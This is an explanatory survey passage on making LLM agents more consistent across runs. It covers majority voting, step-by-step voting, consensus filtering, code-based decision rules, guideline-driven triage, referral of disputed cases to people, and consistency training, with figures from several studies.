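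In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five-sample voting on every mathematics problem with an ideal gate that uses voting only when it will help. With models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, the gate was 9 to 74 percent more accurate in relative terms and used less than a third of the computation. No real gate can identify those problems perfectly, so these figures are an upper limit on what selective voting could gain.

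Agents built on larger models gained little from voting in Mehta's question-answering study, which simulated votes by drawing from stored runs. Depending on the model, a three-run vote raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and a ten-run vote changed it by between −0.4 and +4.4 points. Llama 3.1 70B was right in 73.6 percent of single runs. A three-run vote would have raised that to 83 percent if the model had been equally likely to be right on every question and each question had only one possible wrong answer. The vote reached only 75.6 percent, so the errors must have been concentrated on questions that the model usually got wrong.

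Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a bad path. The small gain shows that errors repeat, but not why. Mehta also contrasts it with the 5 to 17 points that voting added in older work by Wang and colleagues on single answers. The comparison is uneven because the older work used 40 samples, weaker models and a greedy baseline.

### From answers to actions

The result of a vote, like a measure of disagreement, depends on which actions count as the same. Suppose an agent requests the right referral in 60 percent of runs, but under three equally common labels, and places no order in the other 40 percent. If the vote compares raw text, "no order" wins about half the time with five runs, and even more often as runs are added. Treating the three labels as one action lowers the five-run figure to 32 percent. Wang and colleagues limited their method to fixed sets of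 answers for this reason, but suggest it could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree.

The vote also has to happen before any irreversible action. If five copies of the refund agent each carry out their own decision, the customer could receive five refunds. Each agent should only propose an action, using a separate copy of the order database if it needs to write anything, and the scaffold should then carry out only the winning proposal. This is harder when the agent has to email the customer and wait for a reply, because sending the email is already an action the customer will notice.

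Five runs cost about five times as much as one. The scaffold can reduce this cost by stopping as soon as three runs agree, which always gives the same winner as completing all five. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time would then need 3.3 runs per request on average.

A checker, such as the tests that pick the best of several coding attempts, can find a correct answer even when most runs are wrong. If an agent fixes a bug in 40 percent of its runs, at least one of five runs will contain a correct fix 92 percent of the time, and perfect tests would find it. A vote would choose a correct fix only 32 percent of the time if all the wrong fixes were alike. The shop probably can't use a checker for refunds, because a program that could recognize the right decision could make the decision itself.

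### Voting at every step

Complete runs of a long task rarely match, so a vote among them may have no clear winner. The scaffold can instead sample several versions of the next action at each step and carry out the most common one.

Suppose an agent takes the right action with probability 0.95 at each of 24 steps, and any mistake spoils the run. A single run succeeds 29 percent of the time. With a five-way vote at every step, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent, and the run succeeds 97 percent of the time. Five complete runs would need the same 120 model calls, but at least two of them would be correct only 46 percent of the time. With fewer than two, a vote among the runs could choose the right result only through a lucky tie-break.

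*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move. The scaffold sampled answers until one led every other by k votes.

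If there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This follows from swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and the original is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely.

If the agent had a 99.9 percent chance of getting each move right and used no voting, it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 10,000 moves. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of error on each move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole solution has a 99.9 percent chance of being perfect. In the trial, every move was correct.

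The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some of the model's errors were not. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The first two votes on a move were also both wrong more often than chance would explain. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted instead of repairing them, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

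The expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time, but 1,000 steps only 0.004 percent of the time. With that many steps between votes, too few runs produce matching sequences for a vote to work.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt gave the strategy, so each position had only one right move, and no move affected anything outside the program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test long sequences of model calls. By contrast, a refund agent can reasonably read the policy or look up the order first, so votes at that step may split between two good options. If the agent misreads the policy in most samples, voting makes the misreading more likely to prevail. When each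 sample has a probability p = 0.4 of being right and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time.

### Comparing one vote with another

Trials of voting usually report accuracy. To test whether voting makes an agent more consistent, researchers have to hold the vote twice and compare the winners. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) did this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a study of whether agents take the same steps in different languages. They ran two models ten times on each of 300 tasks at temperature 0.7. For each task, they compared the most common sequence of tools in five of the runs with the most common sequence in the other five.

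The two votes agreed more closely than two single runs did. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, the gain was 0.078 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.071 for Sarvam-M. Single runs at that temperature scored about 0.76 for Gemma and 0.60 for Sarvam, so voting removed roughly a third of Gemma's disagreement and less than a fifth of Sarvam's, compared with about nine-tenths in the two-action example with p = 0.9.

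On this measure, greedy decoding did better than five-run voting and needed only one run. At temperature zero, the same two models scored about 0.91 and 0.88. Greedy decoding isn't always a good substitute, since one coding model lost 15 points of accuracy with it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how voting changed the agreement between languages. The gain was largest, about 0.10 on average, where all five runs matched in 5 to 20 percent of cases. Outside that range, it was between 0.02 and 0.03. Voting can add little when runs already agree, or when they agree so rarely that there is no majority. On the benchmark with the longest sequences, which averaged about 11 tool calls for Gemma, all five runs matched only 2 percent of the time, and voting raised agreement by 0.005.

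The scaffold in this study never executed the tool calls, so different tool results couldn't make the runs diverge further. The scores are also based only on tool names, not arguments.

### Consensus about the evidence

*TrustTrade* applies consensus to the information a trading agent reads instead of to its decision. Several models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, separately write reports on a company's finances, market data, news and public sentiment. The system breaks these reports into single claims and compares claims from different reports:

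similarity = λ × (similarity of meaning) + (1 − λ) × exp(−|x − x′| / σ)

Here x and x′ are the numbers in the two claims, λ sets the balance between words and numbers, and σ sets how quickly the match weakens as the numbers move apart. Claims that are similar enough form a group. Each group's score combines the share of reports that support it with how closely its claims match, and the trading agent gives less weight to groups with low scores.

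In a test on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024, this filter raised the average return from about 10 to 26 percent, but it also raised the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) from about 3 to 8 percent. Like the other backtests, this one is weak evidence of better trading, since it covers only three technology stocks over one quarter.

*TrustTrade* also reports better consistency, but it measures how often the agent's judgments at intermediate stages match its final action in the same run. An agent could score perfectly on this and still buy on one run and sell on the next. The paper acknowledges that the filter may suppress a correct claim that only a minority of reports contain. The filter could also keep a false claim, since several models that read the same false news story will probably agree about it.

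### Writing the decision rule once

Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write a trading strategy as a program instead of asking it for a decision each day. A fixed simulator then ran the program on daily prices for two cryptocurrencies and five US stocks from 2021 through 2025. A saved program makes the same trades every time it runs on the same prices, so inconsistency can arise only when the model writes the program. Somebody can read and test the program before it trades.

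The six models each wrote programs for 270 requests, five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7. Some requests stated every rule, some left out details such as thresholds, and some gave only a goal. Zhang and colleagues scored the programs by their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility. They report that the average scores at the two temperatures differed by less than 0.008 at every level of difficulty.

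That holds for each model's average over all requests but not for the separate levels of difficulty. At the higher temperature, Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.604 to 0.632 on requests with missing details and fell from 0.734 to 0.705 on requests that gave only a goal. These changes are still small, but they are changes in averages, so they can't show whether the individual strategies stayed the same.

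Zhang and colleagues compared programs that one model wrote for the same request. The standard deviation of the programs' results was typically about a tenth of that between different requests. On 633 further requests taken from real sources, the standard deviation between requests was about 0.27, which implies roughly 0.03 between programs for the same request. This variation is modest, but two programs with the same Sharpe ratio could still trade on different days.

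The result isn't directly comparable with the unstable daily trading described earlier, in which the models had to devise their own approach. Many of the requests here already included a strategy, and when a request includes every rule, all correct programs should make the same trades. Requests that give only a goal are the fairest comparison. A saved program also repeats its mistakes, although correcting one line may fix every affected case.

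### Following a written guideline

Refund requests and patients' symptoms arrive as ordinary language, so a program can't apply a rule until something has extracted the facts. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, give that job to a language model and leave the final decision to fixed code. Their system handles telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. It works from the notes of a call as follows:

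1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reason for calling.
2. A search narrows 314 professional guidelines to a few candidates, and the model selects one.
3. The model answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline. One question, for example, asks whether the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.
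4. The code goes through the questions from the most urgent level to the least urgent and takes the first "yes". The level of that question is the recommendation.

Janiszewski and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 50 scenarios and compared it with three simpler methods, all using GPT-5.2. They scored each answer by which of five urgency bands it fell into.

| Method | Right on all ten runs | Right on some | Wrong on all ten | Average accuracy |
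|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 47 | 3 | 0 | 96.6% |
| Guideline text in the prompt | 43 | 6 | 1 | 91.8% |
| Model alone | 28 | 10 | 12 | 65.8% |
| Model with web search | 28 | 13 | 9 | 70.6% |

The model alone was wrong on all ten runs in 12 of the 50 scenarios. Its answer changed between runs in only 10 scenarios, which must be the 10 that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. In each of the 12, it therefore gave the same wrong answer ten times, and no vote could have corrected it. Even a vote that picked the right answer whenever any run produced it would have got only 38 scenarios right.

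Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. With the step-by-step questions added, four more scenarios had ten correct runs, too few to be sure of a difference. Single runs on a larger set of 566 scenarios provide better evidence. On a finer scale of 14 recommendations, accuracy was 95 percent for ALLMTS and 90 percent for the guideline text alone.

These scenarios favour the system, as Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The guidelines' publisher wrote each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline. The system's accuracy was only 41 percent on one outside set of cases and 58 percent on another. Clinical experts thought those cases lacked the details needed to apply the guidelines, and the system treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent. A real caller may also leave out an important symptom, but a nurse could ask about it.

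### Sending disputed cases to a person

Disagreement between runs is at least a rough sign of error, so an operator can let the agent act when its runs agree and send the other cases to a person. Suppose the shop requires three runs to agree. If every valid request has a 5 percent chance of denial on each run, all three runs will wrongly deny the same request about once every eight days. However, staff will have to decide about 140 of the 1,000 requests each day, nearly all of which the agent would have paid after a majority vote.

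Mehta simulated this rule on the question-answering runs. The last two columns below, calculated from the published averages, show the accuracy of the majority answer on the referred questions and the share of wrong majority answers that all three runs gave.

| Model | Questions answered without a person | Accuracy on those | Majority accuracy on referred questions | Errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
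| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 87% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 88% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 88% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 73% | 70% | 62% |

The rule raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 percentage points over a single run for three of the models, but it barely helped Gemini. Under a stricter version that required five runs to agree, GPT-5 answered only 48 percent of the questions but got 90 percent of those right.

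A person would need to handle 35 to 46 percent of the questions, and the majority answer was already right on most of those. Mehta didn't test how well people would answer them. A reviewer who sees the agent's majority answer and finds it right seven times out of ten may start approving it without looking closely. Mehta also warns that the filter could refer questions from some groups, such as people who write in a minority language, more often than questions from others. The shop might then keep those customers waiting longer.

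Referral can't catch errors on which the runs agree. Of Claude's wrong majority answers, 42 percent were unanimous, and referral would also have missed all 12 triage scenarios that GPT-5.2 always got wrong. If the refund agent denies the same 50 valid requests on every run, it will refer none of them. To find these mistakes, somebody has to check a random sample of the undisputed decisions against the policy. In this example, checking 59 decisions gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrongful denial.

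### Training for consistency

Voting and referral require several runs of every request. Training could instead make single runs more alike, so that the operator pays for the improvement once. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that rewards similar outputs without labels for the correct ones. It minimises

the average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

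where x is the input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two variations, such as different wordings or different random samples, and d measures how far apart the outputs are.

An agent that denies every valid refund gets a perfect inconsistency score of zero. Training a model towards its own most common answer has the same weakness as voting with an unlimited number of runs. If the training succeeded completely, an agent that was right 60 percent of the time on a request would always be right, and one that was right 40 percent of the time would always be wrong. The paper proposes estimating in advance how the agreement signal relates to bad behaviour, to predict whether a method will help or harm.

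*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) aims to make a model reach the same answer across samples, even at a high temperature, while its reasoning still varies. It measures the share of sampled answers that match the majority, which is a direct measure of run-to-run consistency, though for answers rather than actions.

Other methods address changes to the input. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains agents to make the same decisions when a developer renames their tools, by reducing the difference between the agent's probabilities under the old and new names. This doesn't necessarily make reruns more alike, since an agent can be equally erratic under both names.

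Training on correct outcomes avoids rewarding consistent mistakes, but someone has to supply those outcomes. It can also make an agent worse at some tasks while its average performance improves, as may have happened in the banking tests by Milletarì and Kundu. A shop that retrained its agent would therefore have to rerun both the requests the agent already handled well and the ones the shop was trying to fix.
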